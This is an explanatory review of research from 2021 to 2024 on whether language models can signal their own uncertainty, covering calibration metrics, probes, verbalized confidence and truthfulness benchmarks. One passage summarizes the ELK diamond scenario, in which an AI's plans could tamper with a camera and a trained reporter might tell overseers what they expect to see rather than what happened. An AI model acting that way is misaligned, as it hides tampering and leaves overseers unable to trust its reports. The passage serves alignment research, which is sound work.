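# How research on what language models know about their own knowledge developed, 2021 to 2024

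## What it means for a language model to know what it knows

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). It produces an answer by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Nothing in this procedure separately checks the facts, so a guess can be worded as fluently as a statement that appears many times in the training data. Since about 2021, researchers have been trying to find out whether anything in a model or its output distinguishes guesses from well-supported answers, so that a user could tell which answers are likely to be wrong. They often ask whether a model knows what it knows, as in the title of *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic. In most of this work, a model counts as knowing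 what it knows if some measurable signal tends to be high when its answers are right and low when they are wrong, which need not imply any awareness.

### Four places to look for a warning

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" Gemma 2 9B is a Google model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can download. The Volvo B58 is a bus, and the correct answer is Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The model's most probable answer was "BMW", by a wide margin.

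The most direct check is the answer probability, the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to each token of its answer. It was 0.761 for "BMW", 0.012 for "Volvo" and close to zero for "Volvo Buses", so a user who relied on it would have had no warning. Calculating it requires token probabilities, which companies do not always provide. GPT-4 did not expose any when Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ran their experiments for *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) point out in *Factual Confidence of LLMs* that the measure depends partly on how the model words a claim, so a correct answer loses probability when it can be phrased in several ways.

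Another method is to ask the model how confident it is. The model writes its answer, called verbalized confidence, as a number or a phrase such as "fairly sure", so collecting it requires only the text. Gekhman and colleagues tried this on several numerical scales and dropped it because it performed poorly, so they report no figure for the Volvo question. They instead used a related method, P(True), which shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and takes the probability of the token "True" as the score. "BMW" received 0.941, while "BMW Group" (wrong) and "Volvo Buses" (right) tied at 0.980. Surveys disagree about the access that P(True) needs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) lists it as workable from text alone, whereas *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large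 Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists it as requiring the model's internals. The exact value requires token probabilities, but someone with only the text can approximate it by asking many times and counting how often the model answers "True".

Anyone who can send a model the same question twice can also check whether its answers agree. If the answer is different each time, the model probably has no firm basis for any of them. Semantic entropy, a well-known version of this check, measures how much the answers vary in meaning rather than wording. Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers to the Volvo question, and "Volvo Buses" never came up. "BMW" had a probability of 0.761, so it would make up roughly three samples in four, and the disagreement among samples would be a weak warning at best.

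The last signal comes from inside the model. Gemma, like other language models, consists of a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a vector of a few thousand numbers, called the hidden state, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from hidden states, in this case whether an answer is correct. Gekhman and colleagues used the simplest kind, a linear probe, which multiplies each entry of the vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. They trained it on other questions that the model answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. On the Volvo question, the probe gave "BMW" 0.024 and "Volvo Buses" 0.465. It scored the right answer higher in all eight possible pairs of a right and a wrong candidate, compared with five for P(True) and three for the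 answer probability. This signal is the most demanding to obtain, since it requires the model's weights and a set of questions with known answers.

The Volvo question is limited evidence in favor of hidden states, because Gekhman and colleagues picked it to illustrate a gap between what a model encodes and what it outputs. Even here, the probe scored the correct answer at 0.465, below one half, so a plain true-or-false reading would have rejected that answer too. On about 1,700 test questions, their probe ranked answers better than any score they built from token probabilities, but the relative advantage was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama, a model from Meta. A probe that works also shows only that the information is present in the hidden state, not that the model uses it when it answers.

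All of these scores can apply to an existing answer. Kadavath and colleagues added P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", which is the predicted probability, given only the question, that the model will answer correctly. They stress that P(True) is about the world, while P(IK) is meant to be about the model. But a system could do well at P(IK) by learning which questions are hard for everybody, without any information about its own gaps. Accurate P(IK) predictions would still be useful, because they would let a system abstain (decline to answer) near its knowledge boundary, the line between what it can answer correctly and what it cannot.

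### How to grade a confidence score

A model is calibrated when the confidence it assigns to its predictions matches how often it is right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the standard example that out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, for every confidence level p, the probability of being right given confidence p must equal p. They also showed that an older, small image classifier had confidence close to its accuracy, while a much deeper and more accurate one was clearly overconfident.

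With finite data nobody can check every value of p, so researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is a bin, |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in it, n is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence within a bin. A perfect ECE is zero. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, so ECEs from different papers are not strictly comparable.

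Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Farquhar and colleagues explain it as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for forecasts in 1950, reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

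Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly and attaches a confidence of 70% to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. But its AUROC is only 0.5, because a constant confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. If the same model always attaches 90%, the calibration gap is 0.2 and the Brier score rises to 0.25, the same score it would get by attaching 50% to every answer. If it instead attaches 60% to all its right answers and 50% to all its wrong ones, it is poorly calibrated, but its AUROC is 1 because every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

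| Confidence, for a model that is right 70% of the time | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 90% on every answer | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 60% on right answers, 50% on wrong ones | 0.43 | 0.19 | 1 |

Which quality matters depends on the use. A hospital that sends the least certain tenth of a model's answers to a doctor needs discrimination, whereas a patient who reads "90% sure" needs calibration. Calibration is easier to fix, because rescaling the scores without changing their order can bring confidence into line with accuracy. This rescaling does not change the AUROC. The claim that a method "improves confidence" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies calibration or discrimination.

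Training a text predictor to be a chat assistant can disturb its calibration. This training relies partly on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and the model is trained to make the sort they prefer more probable. After that, a token's probability is no longer just an estimate of how ordinary text continues. Kadavath and colleagues found that RLHF models looked miscalibrated, but that adjusting the temperature, a single number that flattens or sharpens all the probabilities together, made them fairly well calibrated on several tests.

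Probes and other trained methods have a different weakness, distribution shift, which occurs when the data they are used on differs from the data they were trained on. For example, a probe trained on trivia questions may be used on medical ones. Farquhar and colleagues trained a simple hidden-state classifier on one set of questions and found that it performed worse on another. They argue that a warning is most useful on such unfamiliar questions.

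### Why the model is unsure, and why it is wrong

A model may be unsure because it lacks knowledge, which is called epistemic uncertainty, or because of ambiguity or chance in the data, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. More or better training data could in principle remove the first kind but not the second. Liu and colleagues illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with the question "What is the capital of this country?", which even a perfect model could not answer without knowing which country is meant. Uncertainty about an obscure person's date of birth is epistemic, because there is exactly one right answer and the model may not have learned it.

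Only the epistemic part of a model's uncertainty reflects what it knows, and the signals above do not isolate that part. For example, a model might give ten different answers to an ambiguous question, all of them reasonable. Bayesian statistics separates the two parts by averaging over many plausible settings of the model's weights. The uncertainty that remains within each setting is aleatoric, and the disagreement between settings is epistemic. This is impractical for a model with billions of weights, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists substitutes that need less computation, such as ensembles that vary only a small add-on to the weights. Farquhar and colleagues do not attempt the division. Much of the experimental work avoids the problem by choosing questions with short, unambiguous answers. This is sensible, but good results on trivia may not carry over to the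 vaguer questions that people ask in practice.

Hallucination is a broad term for any fluent output that is false or unsupported by its source. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" more narrowly, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked about the molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, even with the same instructions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a clearer example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. These are random guesses, which repeated sampling reveals because the answers change.

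Kalai and colleagues argue that such guesses are to be expected. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, and if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, their analysis predicts that a model will get at least a fifth of such facts wrong after its initial training. They think models keep guessing after later training because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a score.

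Errors that come from a shared misconception are harder to detect. *Language Models* (2023), an introduction for general readers, gives the example of the false claim that vaccines cause autism, which a model may encode as a pattern if its training data repeat it often enough. Such a model could give the false answer a high probability, repeat it in every sample and write that it is certain. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) concludes that errors from wrong internal knowledge usually come with low uncertainty, so uncertainty methods will mostly miss them. A probe can avoid this problem because its training labels come from an answer key and can mark a confident error as an error. But part of the knowledge then comes from whoever wrote the answer key.

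The Volvo answer falls between the two. The model has apparently confused two things with the same name. Its answer is not a popular myth, but it is too stable to count as a random guess. Many real errors are probably like this, and an average score over a whole test set does not separate the different kinds of error.

### The claim that the field moved inward

Many recent papers repeat parts of a common account of how this research developed. In that account, researchers began asking models to put their confidence into words in 2022, the stated confidence turned out to be too high, and attention moved to the models' internal states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Lin and colleagues (2022) with introducing verbalized confidence and describes the overconfidence that later studies kept finding. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models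 via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) attributes "a shift toward internal signals" to the fact that false statements can receive high probability.

The reason is sound, but the chronology is doubtful. Kadavath and colleagues had already trained a predictor on top of their model's final layer by 2022, and they mention that Lin and colleagues had studied a signal analogous to P(True) alongside the verbal one. Research on what models write about their confidence has also continued. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* reads an accuracy signal from hidden states to correct those written statements. The chronology also depends heavily on how one classifies token probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues class them as external because an outside observer can see them, and by that definition much of the early work was not internal. If everything except the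 written words counts as internal, researchers used internal signals from the beginning. A fair test separates what the model writes, the probabilities it assigns, and its hidden states.

Any such test depends on which experiments one looks at. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a review of methods, began with existing surveys, added the baselines used for comparison with the surveyed methods, and finished with a keyword search of recent conference papers. The cases below are fewer, and are mainly experiments that later authors repeatedly cite as starting points. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, traces stated confidence to Kadavath, Lin and Tian; hidden-state probing to Burns and to Azaria and Mitchell; and the study of repeated answers to Kuhn and Farquhar. The cases also include work from 2021 that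 preceded these experiments and work from 2024 that shows what the probing led to. Choosing cases by reputation favours methods that succeeded, and it cannot show how many researchers were working on each signal in a given year, which would require counting publications.

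## Reading confidence from answer probabilities in 2021

Researchers who wanted to know when to believe a language model took most of their early tools from work on classifiers, programs that choose one label from a fixed list. A classifier computes a score for each label, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of the winning label serves as the confidence. Guo and colleagues found that adjusting the temperature, or temperature scaling, was often the best repair for overconfident classifiers. This divides every logit by the temperature T before the softmax:

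pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of label i. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities and a T below 1 sharpens them, but the most probable label stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Researchers choose T using held-out examples with known answers. Guo and colleagues assume that these examples come from the same distribution as the test examples, which is often untrue in practice.

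In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) applied these tools to BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that researchers adapt to tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Both models were well calibrated on data similar to that used to adapt them. On unfamiliar data, their calibration error was up to 3.5 times lower than that of simpler models.

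*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) studied when a system should abstain. The system had to answer as many questions as possible from a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar sources while keeping its accuracy at 80% on those it answered. It answered 48% of the questions when it relied on the model's own probabilities, and 56% when it used a separate program trained to predict the model's errors. The paper called this program a calibrator, but it improved discrimination, because only the ranking of the answers by confidence determines which ones to withhold.

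### Are question-answering models calibrated?

Unlike BERT-style classifiers, which choose from a list of labels, text generators can write anything. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested three generators: Google's T5, Facebook's BART and OpenAI's GPT-2. The paper came out in a journal in September 2021. Most of its experiments use a T5 with 3 billion parameters (learned weights) and UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained further on many question-answering datasets.

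The questions came from 16 datasets. Eleven were multiple-choice and covered science, common sense and reading comprehension, and one of these was a much harder exam spanning many subjects. The other five were extractive, meaning the answer is a phrase in an accompanying passage. Jiang and colleagues fitted their repairs on some datasets and tested them on others.

To get a confidence, they divided the answer probability by the total for all the candidate answers:

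P_N(Y | X) = P(Y | X) / Σ P(Y′ | X)

X is the question, Y is an answer, and the sum runs over every candidate Y′. For multiple-choice questions, the candidates are the listed options. For extractive questions, the method searched the passage for likely phrases and kept the best five. In effect, this turns the generator back into a classifier, with the candidates as its labels.

The paper's abstract says that the answer to whether these probabilities are calibrated is "a relatively emphatic no". One question asked which process has oxygen and sugar as its products. The model gave "respiration" a probability that rounds to 1.00 and the correct answer, "photosynthesis", one that rounds to 0.00. The expected calibration errors were as follows:

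| Model or repair | Multiple choice | Harder exam | Extractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.231 | 0.248 | 0.166 |
| UnifiedQA | 0.095 | 0.222 | 0.114 |
| UnifiedQA, fine-tuned with a margin | 0.057 | 0.144 | 0.112 |
| Temperature scaling added | 0.049 | 0.075 | 0.107 |
| Paraphrasing added instead | 0.051 | 0.122 | 0.114 |
| Temperature, paraphrasing and retrieved text | 0.044 | 0.079 | 0.104 |

In the first two columns, the last three rows start from the fine-tuned model. In the extractive column, they start from the original UnifiedQA.

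These errors are worse than they look, because Jiang and colleagues put every candidate into the bins, not just the one the model chose. Most candidates are wrong options with a probability near zero, and they lower the average error. UnifiedQA answered 43.7% of the exam questions correctly. A model with the same accuracy that placed all its probability on one of four options for every question would have an error of about 0.28 on this measure, not far above UnifiedQA's 0.222.

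Ordinary training raises the probability of the right answer without comparing it with the alternatives. The margin method adds a penalty whenever a wrong candidate's log-probability is within a fixed distance of the right answer's. It cut calibration error on the multiple-choice sets by 40% and left accuracy at 76.9%. On the exam, temperature scaling then cut the remaining calibration error roughly in half.

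Distribution shift also affected temperature scaling. The temperature learned on the training datasets was 1.35, but the best value for the multiple-choice test sets was 1.13, so the combined method flattened the probabilities too much and made some overconfident predictions underconfident. Adding retrieved text, the opening sentences of a relevant Wikipedia article, lowered the calibration error but reduced multiple-choice accuracy from 76.9% to 74.4%. None of the methods improved calibration much on extractive questions, possibly because phrases that a search procedure picks out are harder to tell apart than options that a person wrote.

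Jiang and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration, but not discrimination, which is how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. Their results therefore show that the probabilities matched the actual rate of correct answers more closely on average, but not that discrimination improved.

The "emphatic no" also depended on which models were tested. When UnifiedQA grew from 3 billion to 11 billion parameters, its calibration error fell from 0.095 to 0.067 on the multiple-choice sets and from 0.222 to 0.175 on the exam. In contrast, Guo and colleagues had found that larger image classifiers were more overconfident. Jiang and colleagues suggest that language models have so much training text that a larger model can use its capacity to learn more facts. Kadavath and colleagues later found that language models were well calibrated on questions with explicit options, and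 that calibration again improved with size in almost all cases. They also found that calibration depended heavily on the format of the question, so a poor result may partly reflect how the researchers asked.

### One answer, many wordings

A language model can split its probability among different wordings of the same answer. Paraphrasing addressed this problem, which classifiers do not have. In one question, Addison has practiced for a driving test for months, and the correct description of Addison is "devoted". The model gave "devoted" a probability of 0.04 and "dedicated" 0.94. The two words mean almost the same thing here, so the low probability reflects the choice of word more than doubt about Addison.

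Jiang and colleagues generated paraphrases by translating each candidate into German and back, then added up the probabilities of the five most frequent versions. This reduced the error on the exam from 0.144 to 0.122, a smaller reduction than temperature scaling gave. Paraphrasing mainly helped with short questions, and using more than ten paraphrases added little.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) describe the general problem in *Surface Form Competition*. "Computer" and "PC" can express the same answer and split its probability, so if only "computer" is listed as an option, it can score lower than a wrong option with fewer synonyms. Their correction divides each option's probability by the probability the model gives it in that kind of task without the particular question, so that common phrases do not score higher just because they are common.

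*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that unlisted wordings cannot change which option wins if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Suppose the first option has a probability of 0.6, the second has 0.2, and all other strings share the remaining 0.2. Even if all those strings were synonyms of the second option, its total would reach only 0.4. However, the first option's true total could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8, so a method can choose the right answer and still misstate how sure the model is.

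Confidence is much harder to read from answer probabilities when answers are free text, because there is no list of candidates to normalize over and no way to list every acceptable wording in advance. Grading is also harder, because a correct answer may not match the reference answer word for word. Jiang and colleagues considered datasets with free-form answers but left them out for this reason. Semantic entropy later offered a way around the problem by grouping sampled answers by meaning.

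### Matching a chatbot's words to its accuracy

Chatbot users usually see a model's words, not its probabilities. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) asked whether phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" appeared when an answer was likely to be wrong. They tested BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, on trivia questions without letting it look anything up. It answered about 5% correctly. In the final test, human raters judged 1,062 of its 3,793 answers to be confident, and only 13.7% of those confident answers were right.

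Their remedy combined a calibrator with a modified version of the chatbot. The calibrator was a small network that took the chatbot's hidden states for the question and the answer as input and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They trained it on 50,000 questions, marking an answer as correct if it contained one of the accepted names. The modified chatbot was designed to reword an answer to sound confident or doubtful while keeping its content. The system used the confident wording when the calibrator's estimate was above 0.375 and the doubtful wording otherwise.

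The chatbot's overall accuracy barely changed. The share of its confident-sounding answers that were correct rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, but only 72 answers now sounded confident, so the number that were both confident and correct fell from about 145 to 28. This is reasonable for a chatbot that is nearly always wrong, though a more accurate one would lose more by expressing so much doubt.

This experiment used hidden states to control what a model wrote about its confidence. Researchers trained GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model, to state a confidence in words more than a year later, so work on internal signals did not begin after work on stated confidence.

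The calibrator's results are weaker evidence that the hidden states held special information. Its expected calibration error was 0.018, but a program that gave every answer a 5% chance of being correct would also do well on that measure. A better test is the average negative log-likelihood, which penalizes giving a low probability to what happened. The calibrator scored 0.165, compared with roughly 0.19 for a constant guess at the chatbot's accuracy. A BERT model that read only the words scored 0.164. Both may have mostly learned which questions are hard, since Mielke and colleagues found that questions beginning with "Who" or "Which" were especially likely to get wrong answers.

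### Truthfulness as a separate goal

Calibration research compares a model's confidence with a set of correct answers. In 2021, other researchers studied what would make a model tell the truth. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) pointed out in *TruthfulQA* that training can reward a false answer if people often write it. They used the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely given the training data. A model that gives such an answer may estimate the probability of the text very well and still be wrong about the world.

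Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer incorrectly, on topics such as health, law and superstition. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave truthful answers to 58% of them, compared with 94% for a person who could use the internet. "I don't know" counted as truthful, so a model could get a perfect score by refusing every question. They therefore also recorded whether answers were informative. GPT-3 was both truthful and informative on 21% of the questions, and the person on 87%.

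Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while a smaller version answered that the mirror would shatter. Part of this trend could be an artifact, because Lin and colleagues had dropped many questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. But GPT-Neo/J, a separate model family that was not used to choose the questions, showed the same trend. When the researchers changed one to three words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, which suggests that the misconceptions, not the phrasing, caused the problem.

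Another test compared the probabilities that models gave to true and false reference answers. No model did significantly better than random guessing. Temperature scaling could not fix this, since it keeps the answers ranked in the same order.

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed a standard for what AI systems say. They called a system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. They preferred to enforce truthfulness rather than honesty, partly because nobody could reliably identify a model's beliefs, and partly because rewarding both honesty and useful falsehoods could teach a system to believe the falsehoods.

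Since no system can always be right, the standard Evans and colleagues propose targets negligent falsehoods, statements that an AI system could have recognized as unacceptably likely to be false. To meet it, a system must decline to answer or express doubt when its answer is too likely to be wrong. A model with good internal probabilities still fails if it states every guess as fact. GPT-3 already showed some of the necessary ability. Evans and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.81 between its confidence and its accuracy on standardized tests, although the correlation could be this strong even if the model were consistently overconfident. They also explain that GPT-3 did not say "I don't know" at the right times because it had learned the phrase from people, whose gaps in knowledge differ from its own.

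Both proposals assume that someone can eventually check the answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the AI safety organization Alignment Research Center, considers cases where nobody can. It describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible plan. A plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the diamond still appears safe. To predict the picture correctly, the AI must in some sense represent the tampering, and the problem is how to get the AI to report it.

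The obvious approach is to train a second component, called the reporter, to answer questions about simple cases that people can judge. One possible reporter, the direct translator, puts the AI's information into human terms. Another, the human simulator, works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers in training, so nobody can tell from the training data which one has been learned. If the human labels contain mistakes, the human simulator fits those labels better than the direct translator does.

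Calibration methods and probes do not solve this, because both need people to write an answer key. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, an account of a contest for solutions, describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a direct translator, unlike a human simulator, distinguishes a real diamond from a convincing fake. The objection is that a reporter could earn the same reward by adding randomness to its answers.

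## Stating confidence in words, from GPT-3 to chat models

In May 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans, who had written *TruthfulQA* the year before, published *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. The paper tested whether training could make GPT-3 state a confidence that reflected gaps in its own knowledge rather than in people's. They pointed out that a token probability measures confidence in one wording of a claim, while a person who says a vaccine will probably work is expressing confidence in the claim itself. They believed they were the first to show a model stating calibrated confidence in its own answers. In 2020, the writer Gwern Branwen had already prompted GPT-3 to express uncertainty about simple trivia.

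### Training GPT-3 on its own error rates

Lin and colleagues chose arithmetic because GPT-3's difficulties with it differ from a person's. GPT-3 beat most people on a computer security quiz but did much worse than they do on questions like 2 × 3 × 7, so it could not state its confidence accurately by copying how people express doubt. The test suite, CalibratedMath, has 21 tasks, including addition, rounding, finding remainders and naming a prime number below 100. Each task has sub-tasks that differ in the number of digits and how the numbers are written, and some are much harder for GPT-3 than others.

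Lin and colleagues used GPT-3's accuracy on a whole sub-task as the training label for each answer. The ideal label would be GPT-3's true chance of getting that question right, but nobody can observe this from a single attempt. They drew 100 questions from each sub-task, recorded GPT-3's answers and calculated the share that were correct. If GPT-3 got 19 out of 100 right, every example from that sub-task received the label "19%", including the 19 correct answers. This made some labels poor. For example, "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low confidence label because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplication questions wrong.

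The training set contained about 10,000 examples, all involving addition or subtraction. Training stopped after about 2,700, when further examples no longer improved the scores on individual questions. A second version of the model expressed its confidence as one of five words instead of a number. Arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than words such as "lowest" and "highest", so the researchers used the names. The model must have learned the names' meanings from the training examples, because "john" does not ordinarily mean any level of confidence.

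The two test sets differed from the training data. Multi-answer questions, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100", have several correct answers and were easier for GPT-3. Its median accuracy across question types was 65% on these questions, compared with 21% on the training questions, so to be calibrated it had to state higher confidence than it had usually seen in training. Multiply-divide questions have one correct answer and were harder than the training questions.

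Lin and colleagues kept GPT-3's original answers fixed and compared four ways of assigning a confidence to them. The first two were the stated number and the answer probability. For the third, the indirect logit, they trained GPT-3 to predict whether its answers were correct and used the probability it gave the token "True" after each answer. The fourth, a constant baseline, gave every answer the single confidence value that scored best on the training set. In the table, MSE (mean squared error) is the Brier score multiplied by 100. MAD (mean absolute deviation) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over bins of equal size, in percentage points. Lower is better for both.

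| Source of confidence | Multi-answer MSE | Multiply-divide MSE | Multi-answer MAD | Multiply-divide MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number (fine-tuned) | 22.0 | 15.5 | 16.4 | 19.0 |
| Answer probability (no training) | 37.4 | 10.4 | 33.7 | 9.4 |
| Probability of "True" (fine-tuned) | 33.7 | 11.7 | 38.4 | 7.1 |
| Constant baseline | 34.1 | 15.3 | 31.1 | 8.5 |

Stated numbers clearly did best on the multi-answer questions, but the answer probability was at a disadvantage there. A model asked to name a prime below 100 may know all 25 and spread its probability over many of them, so a low probability for "7" need not indicate doubt.

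On multiplication and division, where this problem does not arise, the answer probability had the lowest squared error. The stated numbers did no better than the constant baseline on squared error and had the worst calibration of the four. The experiment showed that GPT-3 could learn to state a useful confidence, but it did not show that stated confidence was generally better than token probabilities.

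The result also depended on the training set. When Lin and colleagues trained on multiplication and division instead, the squared error of stated numbers on multi-answer questions rose to 36.3, barely better than the 37.4 for answer probability. They explain that GPT-3 was rarely right more than half the time on the new training questions, so the training data contained few examples of high confidence. The fine-tuned model also seemed to write only percentages that had appeared in training.

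### What GPT-3 was drawing on

One possible explanation is that GPT-3 learned to write out its answer probability. Lin and colleagues reject this because GPT-3's stated confidence did much better than its answer probability on multi-answer questions, and because the two scores were only modestly correlated across sub-tasks. GPT-3 could also have learned simple rules, such as that questions with long numbers are hard. Lin and colleagues tested this by training a small statistical model that was given only the number of digits, the operation and the number format.

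They also trained a linear probe on GPT-3's embedding of each question and answer (a vector that summarizes the text) to predict whether the answer was right. The results are not directly comparable with the table above, because this comparison lists the verbalized model's squared errors as 29.0 and 12.7 instead of 22.0 and 15.5. An appendix lists the same 29.0 and 12.7 for the version that writes words, so the comparison apparently used that version, although the paper does not say so.

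| Source of confidence | Multi-answer MSE | Multiply-divide MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated word | 29.0 | 12.7 |
| Stated number | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Simple rules about the question | 29.7 | 17.7 |
| Linear probe on embeddings | 31.2 | 14.0 |

Neither version was clearly better than both the simple rules and the probe on both test sets. The word version barely beat the simple rules on multi-answer questions, and the number version did worse than the probe on multiplication and division.

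The probe had slightly lower squared error than the constant baseline on each set, which suggests that the embeddings contained some information about which answers were right. The embeddings came from a GPT-3 model with extra training to judge similarity of meaning, so they are only indirect evidence about the original model, though Lin and colleagues expected it to give similar results.

Another test replaced fine-tuning with a prompt containing up to 50 randomly chosen examples, each with a question, an answer and a calibrated confidence, followed by a new question. GPT-3 was visibly miscalibrated with few examples, began to improve at 25, and was almost as well calibrated as the fine-tuned model at 50. The researchers calculated its confidence by averaging the five most probable tokens, weighted by their probabilities, so this was not purely a test of what the model wrote. But 50 examples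 cover only a small part of the range of tasks and difficulty levels, so Lin and colleagues took the result as tentative evidence that GPT-3 already represented something about its chances of being right, and that the examples showed it what to report.

The paper that popularized verbalized confidence already included a probe. In a post about the paper, Lin and colleagues called the work relevant to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it represents internally. They defined an honest model as one that can communicate everything it represents internally and does not misrepresent it. They acknowledged that calibration alone does not establish honesty, since a model could copy the stated confidence of a well-calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs.

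### Chat models without token probabilities

Two months later, Kadavath and colleagues reported that they had tried a natural-language version of P(IK) and abandoned it. Stated confidence became much more important in 2023 because the most widely used models were now chat assistants such as ChatGPT and GPT-4. Their providers returned the text of an answer but generally not the token probabilities, and gave no access to hidden states. To estimate a model's confidence, outsiders could often only ask it or sample several answers.

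There was also evidence that the hidden token probabilities had become less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes two plots comparing the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options A, B, C and D with how often each was correct. The questions came from a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The expected calibration error was 0.007 after the model's initial training on text and 0.074 after post-training, which included RLHF. The plots do not show how well calibrated GPT-4 would have been if asked to state its confidence.

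OpenAI calculated the error of 0.074 by putting all four options into the bins, as Jiang and colleagues had done, and this method gives a small number even for a very overconfident model. GPT-4's accuracy on MMLU was 86.4%, and a model that was equally accurate but always put all its probability on one option would have an error of about 0.068. If GPT-4's accuracy on the subset was similar, the post-trained model's calibration error was about as large as that of a model that was always completely certain.

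A likely cause of the errors is the change of objective. As Tian and colleagues explain in a paper discussed below, reinforcement learning trains a model to concentrate probability on the answers people prefer. The errors did not come from a loss of ability, since OpenAI found that both versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams it tried.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports this explanation by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B, a small model with public weights. The original model and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated, while a version also trained on people's preferences was significantly miscalibrated. The paper measures calibration on the meanings of the model's answers rather than the letters of multiple-choice options, so the effect is not limited to exams like MMLU.

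A model's probabilities can still be useful after post-training. Kadavath and colleagues had largely repaired the calibration of their RLHF models by adjusting the temperature, and *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was well calibrated on questions for the United States medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. When its predecessor, GPT-3.5, gave similar probabilities, its answers were right only 55% of the time. But users can benefit from these results only if they can see the probabilities.

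### Asking ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude for a number

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested whether chat models could state well-calibrated confidence without special training. They asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, and Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and all 817 questions from TruthfulQA. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether each answer was equivalent to the reference answer.

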